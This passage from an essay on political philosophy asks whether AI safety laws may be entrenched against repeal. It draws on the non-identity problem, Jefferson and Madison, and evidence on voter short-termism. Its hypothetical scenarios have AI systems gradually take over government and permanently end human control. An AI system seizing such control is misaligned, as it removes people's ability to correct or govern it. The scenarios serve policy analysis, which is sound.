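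Ekeli's rules avoid part of the dilemma, because the people who use them are elected legislators whom voters can remove. Their effectiveness would depend on how many majorities change their minds or lose their seats during the delay. On the invented figures used earlier, a two-thirds requirement cuts the chance of a repeal within ten parliaments from 89% to 26%. A delay that defeated half of all attempts would cut it only to about 65%, and a delay would have to defeat 17 attempts out of 20 to match the two-thirds requirement. A delay rule as effective as entrenchment would therefore block majorities nearly as often, as Finland's did, and would be open to many of the same objections.

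### When AI moves faster than elections

If the danger from AI is decades away, a three-year delay matters only if people change their minds during it. But if developers will build the first dangerous systems within two years, the delay will end only after those systems exist. For those systems, delaying a repeal amounts to vetoing it, and delaying a new safety law amounts to rejecting it. A power to delay but not veto is attractive largely because the majority can still get its way later, which matters less when the decision is urgent.

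Fast progress also makes the evidence go out of date. The 34 might base their case on systems that are obsolete by the time of the election, and newer systems could be either more dangerous or easier to control. Holding the vote within a few weeks, as in Denmark, rather than after Ekeli's minimum of a year would reduce this problem, but voters would have less time to understand a technical subject. A legislature could also let either side return to court when important new evidence appeared.

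Ekeli's rules apply only to proposed laws, so the 34 could not delay the government if it weakened the safety law by raising its capability threshold without proposing a new law. An ombudsman with a right to written answers could still ask the government for its reasons.

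## Whether people who may never exist can be represented

A vote on AI law can change who is born later, and if the vote leads to human extinction, nobody will be born. Anyone who claims to represent future people therefore has to explain who those people are and what complaint they could have.

### Two AI policies and two populations

Suppose a legislature votes in 2027 on whether to repeal the example clause, and neither choice would kill anyone. If it repeals the clause, developers release powerful systems years sooner, and people are slightly richer for the next century. But the systems gradually take over government, and by 2327 nobody can correct them. People in that year are well fed and mostly content, but have no say in how the world is run. If the legislature keeps the clause, the people of 2327 govern themselves and live considerably better.

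This case follows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, in which a community uses up its natural resources. Repeal seems wrong because of what it does to the people of 2327, but it is hard to identify any one of them whom it harms.

Suppose Mira is born in 2300, after a repeal. She grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Faster AI changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and the differences multiply with each generation. Even a student exchange scheme can affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus programme may have led to more than a million births. Parfit thought it plausible that three centuries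 after a community chose one policy over another, nobody living there would have been born under the other policy. If the legislature had kept the clause, Mira would never have existed. Her life is worth living, so the repeal did not make her worse off, and the same is true of everyone else alive in 2327. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

The non-identity problem arises for person-affecting views, which hold that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone. On the strong version, an act harms people only if they would otherwise have been better off, so the repeal harms nobody in 2327, because the people alive then would not have existed without it. The problem does not arise for people who already exist at the time of the vote. If the systems took control in 2037, most of their subjects would have been alive in 2027, and the repeal could clearly have made them worse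 off.

### Tännsjö's defence of the all-affected principle

If the all-affected principle covers the unborn, it seems to demand the impossible, because they cannot take part in decisions. The Swedish philosopher Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, rescues the principle by denying that major political decisions affect distant generations at all. He considers three kinds of future people:

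- Necessary people will exist whichever way the decision goes. After a few generations there are hardly any, and those few probably live somewhere too isolated for the decision to matter to them.
- Actual people, such as Mira, will exist because of the decision, so it has not made them worse off.
- Merely possible people would have existed if the decision had gone the other way. Tännsjö finds it hard to believe that failing to create people is a way of affecting them.

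On this account the principle still holds, but it gives the people of 2327 no claim to representation in 2027. Ekeli's argument from legitimacy would then fail for everyone beyond the next few generations.

Tännsjö also considers what proxies would do if people did count as affected by decisions that create them. Policy A leads to ten billion very happy people, while policy B leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Proxies for whoever will exist approve of whichever policy the legislature chooses. In *Political Representation of Future Generations*, Zwarthoed (2018) also notices the oddity that such proxies speak for the people they represent no matter how they vote.

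Giving every possible person a proxy vote does not help in choosing between policies that would create different people. If policy A would produce ten billion very happy lives and policy B eleven billion barely worthwhile ones, B wins by a billion votes, which seems wrong. Votes could instead be weighted by how much each person stands to gain. If a very happy life is worth 80 points and a barely worthwhile one is worth 1, A wins by 800 billion points to 11 billion. But a third policy that produced a trillion barely worthwhile lives would then beat A. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö, a utilitarian, accepts it, but few legislatures would want voting rules that lead to it.

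He concludes that for decisions about the distant future, democracy should be a way of finding the morally right answer rather than of adding up everyone's interests. He relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a larger group is more likely to decide correctly if its voters are on average more likely than not to be right. This approach makes proxies unnecessary, but it also counts against the two-thirds requirement. If 199 of 300 legislators favour repeal, the requirement blocks it, even though the theorem favours the majority. A defender of the clause could answer that wrongly repealing a rule is worse than wrongly keeping one, because only the first mistake is irreversible.

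### Duties to whoever comes to exist

People often object to Tännsjö that future generations, whoever they are, will share an interest in not living with badly stored nuclear waste. He replies that people whose lives are worth living must be glad of the policy that led to their existence. He still thinks bad storage is wrong, but not because it wrongs anyone.

Schmidt and Barrett report that some philosophers say living people owe duties to whoever fits a description, such as "the people of 2327". A member of parliament can already oppose a plan that would leave the constituency poorer in 30 years without knowing who will live there then. A proxy could similarly oppose the repeal because the people of 2327, whoever they are, would fare worse under it. This gives the proxy a reason to vote against the repeal, but it doesn't give Mira a personal complaint, because the people who would have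 fared better without the repeal don't include her.

The threshold view does give Mira a complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view holds that a policy can harm people by bringing them into existence below a level that everyone is owed, even if they could not have existed above it. A wrong must still be a wrong to somebody who exists at some time, but the view doesn't require comparing Mira's life with one she could never have had. She does not waive her complaint by being glad to be alive, because people can have a legitimate complaint about a decision without wishing that it had gone the other way. Her lack of rights in 2027 doesn't matter either, since she will have them later and legislators can already damage the interests those rights will protect.

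Whether Mira has a complaint depends on where the threshold lies. If it covers only basic needs such as food and health, she has none. Rawls set a more political standard, under which each generation must leave the next able to maintain just institutions. Mira's generation cannot do that, because it cannot change its institutions. On Rawls's standard, a proxy therefore has a definite reason to oppose the repeal, because repeal would create people with a complaint and keeping the clause would not. The threshold view is less helpful when a policy would leave later people free and comfortable but much poorer than the people who might have existed instead.

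### Extinction and the missing constituency

A world without people contains nobody below the threshold, so it is hard to see how living people could owe it to future people, as a matter of justice, to bring them into existence. Schmidt and Barrett ask, "To whom have we acted unjustly if none come to exist?" They concede that duties of justice to future people may not support the longtermist aim of preventing extinction. Extinction might still be unjust to people now alive, but Schmidt and Barrett doubt that this injustice would make it much worse than a near-extinction from which humanity could recover.

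The difficulty is clearest in T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons for rejecting a principle count. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. People who are never created bear no burden, so they have no standpoint from which to object.

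Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They draw on Parfit's last paper, in which he argued that existence can be good for people without being better for them than never existing. The objection to extinction then comes from the people who would live, and be glad to, if humanity survived. They are wary of the stronger claim that never existing is as bad for someone as a life of no value. Almost every principle prevents some people from existing, so if that claim were true, somebody could reject almost any principle.

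Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, finds a gap in a similar argument by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. If a pill would raise the wellbeing of everyone alive from 8 to 10 but make them all infertile, McMahan thinks that taking it would make things worse, because of the happy people who would otherwise have lived. Roberts agrees that those people matter for their own sakes and that existence would benefit them, but denies that their loss must therefore count. Perhaps a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. That would explain why people must treat any children they have well but need not have children. Roberts is right that McMahan has to rule this possibility out rather than assume it is false.

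Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right about the morality of extinction, their view is a poor basis for representation because a proxy would have to represent everyone who could be born under any policy. Tännsjö's example shows how hard it would be to count these possible people's votes.

### Three disasters compared

Different policies affect different future people, so Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, asks whether it might be more useful to anticipate each policy's consequences than to talk about "future generations". AI disasters also differ in who would exist afterwards. The table leaves out the harm to people alive when the disaster happens, which nearly every moral view condemns, and shows what else would be wrong with each one.

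| Moral view | Extinction | Permanent loss of control, with comfortable survivors | Severe but recoverable collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong person-affecting view | Nothing | Nothing, if later people owe their existence to it | Nothing, if later people owe their existence to it |
| Threshold view | Nothing | Later people's lack of self-government, if the threshold includes it | The deprivation of children born before recovery |
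| Total utilitarianism | The loss of all later happiness | Any fall in total happiness | A temporary fall in total happiness |
| Humanity is valuable for its own sake | The end of humanity | Any loss of what makes humanity valuable | A temporary loss of human flourishing |

If an AI system killed everyone in 2150, nearly all of its billions of victims would be people who are unborn today. On the threshold view, a proxy could speak for them now, since a violent death presumably leaves people with less than they are owed. The generations after 2150 would still lack a representative. They will exist only if humanity survives, so if the proxy failed to protect them, none of them would ever exist to suffer from that failure.

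After a permanent loss of control, the constituency could be enormous, because people might go on being born under the AI systems for thousands of years. Most moral views would condemn this if their lives were wretched. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, also describes people who come to depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. They might not understand what they had lost, so a proxy would be like the guardian of someone who can never complain. Comfortable survivors like Mira are the hardest case. A total utilitarian, who has perhaps the strongest reason to prevent extinction, might even welcome AI rule if it supported a larger and happier population.

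A recoverable collapse leaves the most obvious victims. After an engineered pandemic, for instance, the survivors' children might grow up hungry and without schools or hospitals. They would fall below almost any threshold, so a proxy could speak for them with some confidence. But their society could recover, so the case for entrenching rules to prevent irreversible harm is weakest here. The line between collapse and extinction is not always clear. In another of Finneron-Burns's cases, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive but cannot rebuild the population. Few people who worry about extinction would consider this outcome much better.

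### Rules that need a different ground

The language of representation fits rules that keep later people able to govern themselves, such as a requirement that people can always shut down AI systems used in government, or a limit on how far such systems can control the police and army. If these rules failed, later people would live with the result, and by Rawls's standard they would have a complaint.

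The representation argument fits badly when a rule's only purpose is to prevent extinction. Such a rule protects everyone who would die in the disaster, and the interests of living people may be enough to justify it. But a defender who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent needs another reason.

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes two common reasons to value humanity's survival. Some philosophers want there to be more flourishing lives, and others want to conserve humanity because it is already valuable. Johann Frick takes the second position, citing humanity's capacities for language, moral reasoning, art and science. He argues that people can cherish something without wanting more instances of it, which would avoid the repugnant conclusion. Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is less like the Great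 Sphinx than like a forest, which survives only if somebody keeps planting trees, and nobody can say how many trees are enough. She adds that if humanity consists of its abilities and achievements, it could continue without any humans. This is awkward for defenders of AI safety rules, because AI systems that made art and science might then count as continuing humanity.

A third approach grounds the duty in people who exist or have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Samuel Scheffler's view that much of what people value, including many of their own projects, presupposes that others will live after them. Several philosophers argue that living people therefore owe it to their predecessors and contemporaries not to destroy what those projects depend on. Catriona McKinnon argues that creating a means of extinction damages human security even if extinction never happens.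 Her argument suits AI law well because legislators must regulate a risk without knowing whether the disaster will happen.

The example clause needs both kinds of justification, since a safety case would have to cover loss of control and extinction. Its defenders can claim to protect later people from being born into a world they cannot govern. When they argue that there should be later people at all, they are asking living voters to share a value that a majority in favour of repeal may give less weight.

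## Whether entrenchment wrongs later voters

The majority that wants to repeal the example clause may have a complaint of its own. Suppose a legislature adopts the clause in 2027, and in 2060 a repeal fails although 60% of legislators vote for it. Everyone under 51 was too young to vote when the clause passed. They live under a rule that others chose, and they cannot change it with an ordinary majority.

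### Jefferson's 19-year limit

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy what it produces without owning it. He reasoned that a man who could leave his debts attached to his land might consume in his own lifetime what the land would yield for several generations. He thought the same was true of whole societies, and that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another.

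Jefferson then calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he worked out that half of the adults alive at a given time would be dead 18 years and eight months later, which he rounded up to 19 years. He argued that every debt, law and constitution they had made should expire at that point, and that anyone who enforced it for longer would be using force without right. Gosseries notes that written constitutions last less than 20 years on average, so many countries have come close to Jefferson's limit without planning to.

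Jefferson denied that the power to repeal a law is as good as an expiry date, because factions, bribery, unequal representation and legislative procedure can all keep a later majority from repealing a law it dislikes. He meant this to apply to ordinary laws as well as constitutions. It applies with more force to the example clause, which deliberately adds another obstacle to repeal.

But defenders of the clause can use Jefferson's principle too. Someone with a usufruct normally may not destroy the property. A generation that released an AI system which permanently ended human control would have destroyed something that belonged to everyone after it. Jefferson wanted later people to be free to refuse inherited debts, but they could not reverse the loss of control.

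### Madison on inherited benefits and tacit assent

Madison replied in February 1790 with mostly practical objections (*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*). A government that expired on a fixed date unless people renewed it might leave a gap with no government. Frequent revision would encourage factions, and property would lose value as each deadline approached.

Madison also objected on principle that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens. A debt that pays for repelling an invasion may help the unborn as much as the living. His test was whether the burdens the dead leave to the living exceed the benefits. By that test, the clause treats the voters of 2060 fairly if the danger it spared them outweighs the useful technology it denied them. Fairness then depends on benefits and burdens rather than consent.

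Madison did not want to give up on consent, however, and thought people tacitly agree to established laws they do not oppose. Agmon, writing in the same issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review as González-Ricoy, weakens this idea with a comparison. If a foreign country declared that its laws applied in the United States, but let Americans repeal them by majority vote, Americans would still deny that those laws had authority over them. Tacit assent supports the example clause even less, because Madison inferred assent only where "no positive dissent appears", and a 60% vote for repeal is positive dissent.

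Another remark in Madison's letter supports the clause better. He argued that a majority's right to bind a minority comes from an agreement people made for convenience, not from the law of nature, and that a society could require "a greater proportion" in its constitution if it preferred. On this view, the 60% have no natural right to win. But the voters of 2060 inherited the two-thirds requirement and can object that they never agreed to it.

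### Agmon's lost generation

Agmon argues that Jefferson's plan fails by its own standard, which he takes to be the consent of each person governed. Suppose a country re-enacts its laws in 2027 and again in 2046. Someone who turns 18 in 2028 would live under those laws for 18 years before voting on them. Agmon calls such people a lost generation. Voting every four years would shorten the wait but make the law less stable.

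A majority vote also lacks the consent of the people who lose it, unless they first agreed to accept the result. Voting does not prove that they agreed. Agmon's example is Mohanad, a Palestinian who became an Israeli citizen after Jewish forces conquered his city in 1948. He votes because a sympathetic representative might help him, not because he accepts the state's authority. Looser definitions of consent do not support Jefferson's claim that each generation must re-enact its laws. If living in a country counted as consent, or if it were enough that a reasonable person would consent, every generation would already have consented to the existing laws.

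The strict standard is a problem for anyone who objects to entrenchment on grounds of consent, because by that standard an ordinary AI statute also wrongs the 18-year-olds of 2028 and the 40% who voted against it. Agmon considers whether legitimacy might come in degrees, and compares two states of 100 people, one where 50 have consented to the government and one where nobody has. Someone who wants to minimise violations of the right to consent would prefer the first. Similar reasoning counts against the entrenchment clause. If 60% of legislators vote for repeal, blocking it leaves that 60% on the losing side, whereas passing it would leave only 40% there. Entrenchment may therefore wrong more people than an ordinary law does, but it wrongs them in the same way.

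### González-Ricoy's two concerns

González-Ricoy distinguishes two concerns about constitutional clauses. His "entrenchment concern" is that a clause may go out of date, because its drafters knew little about the future and later people cannot adjust it promptly. His "sovereignty concern" is that later people lose the power to live under rules of their own choosing. This second concern applies even if the clause still suits them perfectly, since they never agreed to it and could not easily change it if they wanted to. He thinks both concerns are more serious when a clause is justified as serving the people it constrains. He considers several remedies, none of them designed for AI.

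One option is to entrench only interests that are unlikely to change. Ekeli, for example, would protect the natural resources that later people need to meet their basic physiological needs. The example clause does this only in part. People in 2060 will almost certainly want to stay alive and run their own affairs, but the clause protects those interests by specifying a capability level and requiring a safety case, both of which may be obsolete by then. If engineers had found a better way to establish that a system was safe, the clause would still require the old one. Even a clause that matched later people's interests would not address the sovereignty concern.

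Abstract wording would go out of date more slowly. The constitution could impose a general duty to prevent irreversible harm from AI, and courts could work out what that required as the technology changed. But judges, whom voters usually cannot remove, would then decide technical questions, and developers would not know in advance what they had to prove. Later voters would gain little power, because they could influence the clause only indirectly, through the courts. A compromise would entrench the duty to obtain an approved safety case and let an ordinary statute set the capability level at which the duty applies. A government could then raise that level too far, but it would have to do so openly, in a vote.

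### Demanding adoption

Another remedy is to adopt the clause only after unusually careful and inclusive debate. González-Ricoy describes a man who, while sober, gives a friend his phone and asks the friend not to let him ring his ex-wife if he gets drunk. Most people would not say the man has lost his freedom when the friend later refuses to return the phone, because he was in a better state to decide when he handed it over. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman and others defend constitutions in a similar way. If citizens adopt a clause after such debate, its rigidity mainly restrains politicians who are thinking about the next election, and citizens can still change it through an equally careful process.

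The conditions for such a process are demanding, and might include a convention of citizens chosen by lot, expert advice, a referendum with a minimum turnout, and a paid national holiday for discussion before the vote. Spain did almost the opposite in 2011. Its parliament drafted a constitutional limit on public debt in August, when most citizens were on holiday, and adopted it with little discussion and no referendum.

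An AI clause could easily have the same problem. A legislature that adopted it in the week after a frightening accident would resemble the drunk man more than the sober one, and the 60% who wanted to repeal it in 2060 might have thought about it for years. The example clause sets a high bar for repeal but none for adoption. At a minimum, it should need a two-thirds vote in two successive parliaments before it takes effect, perhaps with a temporary statute in force meanwhile.

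Even then, the comparison with the phone is imperfect. The man who wakes up sober is the same man who gave the phone away, but the voters of 2060 will mostly be different people from the voters of 2027. González-Ricoy accepts that these later voters could still complain that they had no part in the debate, however good it was.

### Sunset clauses and conventions

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. González-Ricoy thinks the drawbacks of such clauses are probably insurmountable for rules that protect future generations, since those rules depend on stability. He cites research by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, who found that citizens' support for long-term policies depends on whether they expect later governments to abandon those policies. An expiry date also forces people to reconsider a rule at a time that suits nobody, even if they are happy with it.

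If the example clause lapsed, developers could release dangerous AI systems without any legislature having decided to allow it. If renewal needed two-thirds, just over a third of legislators could end the protection, whereas the original clause lets a minority of that size preserve it. A drafter could avoid this by letting the two-thirds requirement expire while keeping the rule itself in force as an ordinary statute. After 12 years, say, a bare majority could repeal the rule, but it would have to vote to do so. This would answer much of Jefferson's complaint without the risk of an accidental lapse.

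González-Ricoy is more favourable to regular constitutional conventions. Some 14 American states require the legislature to ask voters periodically whether to call one, and Fiji's 1990 constitution required a review every ten years. He defends a version in which each generation would hold at least one convention, and the existing text would stay in force unless the convention and then a referendum changed it. Later people could no longer say that they never had an opportunity to change the constitution. Tremmel similarly recommends constitutional reform commissions at fixed intervals (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2017).

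A convention once in a lifetime would be far too infrequent for a rule about AI. A convention every five years would keep pace better, but would revive some of Madison's worries about factions and uncertainty. The majority required for a change also matters. If the legislature still needs a two-thirds vote to accept a convention's recommendation to repeal the rule, the voters of 2060 may get a better debate but still be bound by the rule.

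A clause that is too hard to change may not last. The editors of the Intergenerational Justice Review warn that people may abandon a very rigid constitution as unworkable, or overthrow it. But a two-thirds requirement offers little protection when one party wins two-thirds of the seats by itself, as Hungary's governing party did in 2010 and 2014.

### Reflective paternalism

Rose thinks the demand for later generations' full self-determination contradicts itself. People who refuse to impose any values on their successors still impose one, self-determination, and their successors might have been content with less choice. A completely free generation would also be free to bind the next one. The demand is impossible to meet anyway, because earlier people shape the laws, the environment and even the identities of later people, whether they mean to or not.

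Some paternalism towards the future is therefore unavoidable, and Rose wants people to practise it knowingly. What he calls reflective paternalism means considering later people's interests in present decisions and using the constitution to preserve the institutions through which they will govern themselves. He argues that destabilising those institutions every 19 years would undermine the self-determination Jefferson wanted to save.

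Rose's premise is that we always affect later people, so having no rule on AI does not leave them free. A legislature that lets companies release whatever they like is also deciding something for the people of 2060. But the 60% complain that the clause binds them, which is more than affecting them. Parents inevitably shape their children's lives, and it does not follow that they may choose whom their children marry. Rose himself sees good reasons to keep constitutional restrictions on later generations to a minimum. His argument supports entrenching a short rule against losing control of AI systems more readily than a detailed licensing scheme.

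### The all-subjected principle

Democratic theorists also disagree about whether a decision should include everyone it affects or everyone it binds. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, a collection of working papers, describes these two main positions as the all-affected principle, which Rose applies to future generations, and the all-subjected principle. In the collection, Vuko Andrić and Ludvig Beckman defend the all-subjected principle, while Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius reject several ways of working out who counts as subject to a law.

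According to Rose, Beckman argues that the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those a law will bind, is no reason to represent the unborn when a law is passed in 2027. On Beckman's view, an old law applies to later people only because they affirm it themselves, actively or by leaving it in place. They are sovereign in their own time and can repeal it, so one generation cannot rule another.

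Rose replies that generations overlap. A law passed in 2027 binds a child born in 2028. In a country whose median age stays at 40, people born after the law passed will be a minority until about 2067. Until then, repeal depends largely on the votes of people who were alive when it passed.

Entrenchment damages Beckman's argument more than overlap does. If a bare majority can repeal a law and does not, we can fairly infer that the majority at least roughly accepts it. Under the example clause, the law's survival shows only that more than a third of legislators accept it. By Beckman's own reasoning, the clause comes closer than an ordinary statute to letting one generation rule another. Beckman (2016) drew much the same conclusion about the climate in *Power and future people's freedom*. On his account, an earlier generation dominates later people when they are vulnerable to its capacity to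 interfere with them. He argues that greenhouse gas emissions hurt later people without dominating them, but that constitutional clauses meant to protect them from climate change are more likely to add to their domination than to prevent it.

One reply, in line with Gosseries's view of inherited amendment rules, is that the 60% in 2060 are bound by contemporaries who insist on the two-thirds requirement, not by the dead. The 60% then have a dispute with those contemporaries rather than with the legislature of 2027, and could reasonably ask them why stability on this subject justifies a majority losing the vote.

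A catastrophe raises a different problem for Beckman's argument, which assumes that a later majority will exist and that its votes will count. Extinction would leave no majority, and after a permanent loss of control even a unanimous parliament in 2060 could not change how AI systems ran the country. Beckman could answer that the legislators who permitted those systems harmed later people but did not rule them. That may be right by definition, but a clause that leaves later majorities free to change almost every other law would then fail his test, while a permission that leaves them unable to change anything would not. If old laws are not a form of rule because later majorities can repeal them, there is a stronger case than usual for letting a clause restrict the power of repeal slightly in order to preserve it.

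In later work, Beckman argues that full democratic legitimacy between generations is impossible because unborn people can neither create nor amend a constitution, and that justice should guide us instead. For the example clause, that means asking how much it would burden later people and how much harm it would spare them.

### Mistaken rules and mistaken permissions

A later supermajority can repeal an unnecessary clause, but a mistaken repeal could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. A defender of the clause therefore concludes that it is better to risk keeping a bad rule too long than removing a good one.

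Invented numbers can illustrate the size of this asymmetry. Suppose each year of an unnecessary clause does one unit of harm and a catastrophe does 1,000. Suppose also that when the two-thirds requirement blocks a justified repeal, the clause survives for 12 more years and so does 12 units of harm. Now imagine 100 occasions on which a majority wants to repeal the clause but falls short of two-thirds.

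If the majority is right about 97 of 100 repeals, blocking those 97 loses 97 × 12 = 1,164 units. Blocking the other three prevents three catastrophes and saves 3,000 units, so the requirement is well worth having. But if the majority is wrong only once in 100 repeals, the requirement loses 1,188 units and saves 1,000. The losses and savings are equal when the majority errs about 1.2% of the time. Because a catastrophe is so much worse than a blocked good repeal, a defender of the requirement has less to prove, but still needs some reason to think that majorities make fatal mistakes at least that often.

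Assuming a worse catastrophe makes this burden easier to meet. If the catastrophe is a loss of a million units, the requirement does at least as much good as harm when majorities err as rarely as 12 times in a million. Almost any rule would then deserve entrenchment once somebody had linked it to extinction, and there would be no obvious place to stop raising the threshold, which is the worry behind Gregory and Maheshwari's substitution test.

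Opponents can also reply that a rule may itself do lasting harm. Patients may die waiting for a drug, and repealing the clause later would not undo those deaths. The clause might keep a system off the market that could have helped to stop a pandemic. Or the regulator might approve systems from only one or two companies with close ties to the government, and the government could use those systems to make itself impossible to remove. The table shows how such possibilities change the calculation, with a catastrophe still counted as a loss of 1,000 units.

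| What happens after a justified repeal fails | Expected cost | Error rate at which blocking repeals breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| The clause lasts 12 more years | 12 | 1.2% |
| The clause lasts 60 more years | 60 | 5.7% |
| The clause lasts 300 more years | 300 | 23% |
| The clause lasts 12 more years, with a 5% chance of harm as bad as a catastrophe | 62 | 5.8% |

The figure of 300 years comes from Tremmel's thought experiment in the Intergenerational Justice Review, in which a nation's founders forbid any change to their constitution for that long. Few real clauses would last so long, but the row shows why an unamendable clause needs a much stronger defence than a two-thirds requirement does. The last row is more troubling, because a 5% chance of lasting harm adds 50 units, more than four times the loss from the delay itself. If keeping the clause were as likely to lead to disaster as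 repealing it, the two mistakes would differ only in the ordinary losses from delay, which count against the clause.

The calculation favours rules that later people can easily correct. If the two-thirds requirement expired after 12 years, or a bare majority could update the safety test, mistakes would not last as long and the defender would have less to prove. But a voter in 2060 could accept every number in the table and still object that the people alive in 2060 should be the ones to make the calculation.

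### Court rulings in Germany and Chile

In its 2021 climate ruling, usually called Neubauer after the activist Luisa Neubauer, Germany's Constitutional Court derived a specific duty from an abstract clause. Article 20a of the constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility for future generations, and mentions neither emissions nor temperatures. The court read it as a duty to reach climate neutrality. It ruled against the climate law because the law left too much of the burden until after 2030 and did not specify in enough detail how the later cuts would be made. It did not find that the emissions targets for the years up to 2030 violated the duty.

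The judges required a plan but left parliament to decide on the cuts, and parliament passed a stricter law by an ordinary majority within two months. The ruling therefore constrained voters only mildly. A similar ruling on AI would be harder to write because, while scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide a country may still emit, nobody can measure how much the release of an AI model reduces later people's freedom.

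In 1997, Chile's Supreme Court used the right to an environment free from contamination to stop the logging project in Tierra del Fuego. González-Ricoy describes a 1988 case in which the court upheld the same right in a lawsuit against the dumping of copper waste on beaches. In the logging case, too much caution would have been easier to correct than too little. A later government could still approve the logging, but no government could quickly restore an old forest that a company had cut down.

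Chile also poses a problem for the view that careful adoption makes a clause legitimate. The constitution that contained this right came from Augusto Pinochet's military dictatorship, which put it to a plebiscite in 1980 without free debate. In 1997 the court used it to overrule an elected government. The ruling may well have benefited later Chileans, but the constitution they inherited hardly reflected the considered judgement of a free people.

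### Germany's debt brake

Germany's constitution has limited government borrowing since 2009, under a rule known as the debt brake. Its supporters defended it as a protection for the young, who would otherwise have to repay their elders' debts. In March 2025 parliament loosened it, exempting most defence spending and creating a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects. Supporters of the change said that young people would otherwise inherit crumbling railways and a country that could not defend itself, while opponents said that the young would have to pay the interest on the new debt. Both sides could claim to be acting for future generations, and the fact that the limit was entrenched was not evidence for either side.

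The change came 16 years after the clause, three years sooner than Jefferson would have required. A two-thirds requirement can evidently give way when circumstances change enough. But the timing of the vote should worry anyone who relies on such a requirement to respect later voters. In February, Germans had elected a new parliament in which two parties that opposed the package, for different reasons, would together hold more than a third of the seats, enough to block the amendment. The outgoing parliament therefore passed it a week before the new one met.

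The example clause would have prevented this, because repeal requires a two-thirds vote in two successive parliaments. In that respect, it protects later voters from an earlier majority as well as constraining them. It would also have kept the old borrowing limit in force at least until the new parliament had voted, and probably for years, with more than a third of its members opposed.

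## Whether voters and legislators neglect the future

A two-thirds requirement is justified only if simple majorities would otherwise make fatal mistakes often enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Its defenders usually assume that they would, on the grounds that voters and elected politicians care too little about the future. Most of the evidence on whether this is true concerns issues other than AI, and it is mixed.

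### Disaster relief and preparedness

The best-known evidence of neglect comes from American natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with votes in 3,141 counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, did not increase the party's vote.

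Each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Federal budgets nevertheless matched electoral incentives better than economic ones. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their tests count against the most obvious meaning, that voters are impatient and have short memories. Such voters would reward spending just before an election more than earlier spending, and the voters in the study did not. They also rewarded disaster relief only when it was paid to individuals, not when it went to whole communities, for example to clear debris. This is discouraging for AI safety, which, like community relief, protects everyone without paying anyone directly.

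Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about disaster prevention. In their 2021 online survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% put prevention before relief and 20% put relief first. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In actual referendums, voters approved nine of 11 state measures on disaster preparedness, slightly above the usual pass rate of 75%.

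Both findings can be true, because the survey told respondents what each governor had spent, whereas few real voters hear about preventive measures such as flood walls until they fail. Gilens and colleagues also cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. On this reading, voters want prevention but cannot tell who provides it, and politicians misjudge what voters want. Publicity could help with both problems.

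The disaster figures also show that protection can weaken without a repeal. Federal preparedness spending, excluding firefighting, fell from $1.41 a person in the three years before the 1988 election to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election, apparently because priorities had shifted to terrorism. A government could underfund an AI regulator in the same way, and the example clause would not prevent it.

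### Electoral budget cycles

If politicians cared only about the next election, they might spend heavily just before it and leave the bill for afterwards. *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, which covers 65 democracies from 1975 to 2005, finds that in most of them elections hardly affect fiscal policy. Where elections do affect it, governing parties gain a little support. Mandon and Cazals (2019) pooled 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, but much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results suggesting that leaders do. Economists who correct for this selection still disagree about whether a modest effect remains.

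This is weak support for insulating policy from elections. It is also only loosely related to the example clause, since a government that spends too much before an election can save more afterward.

### Voting over a shared resource

The strongest experimental evidence in favour of majorities comes from a game in *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014). Each group of five people had a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If a group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

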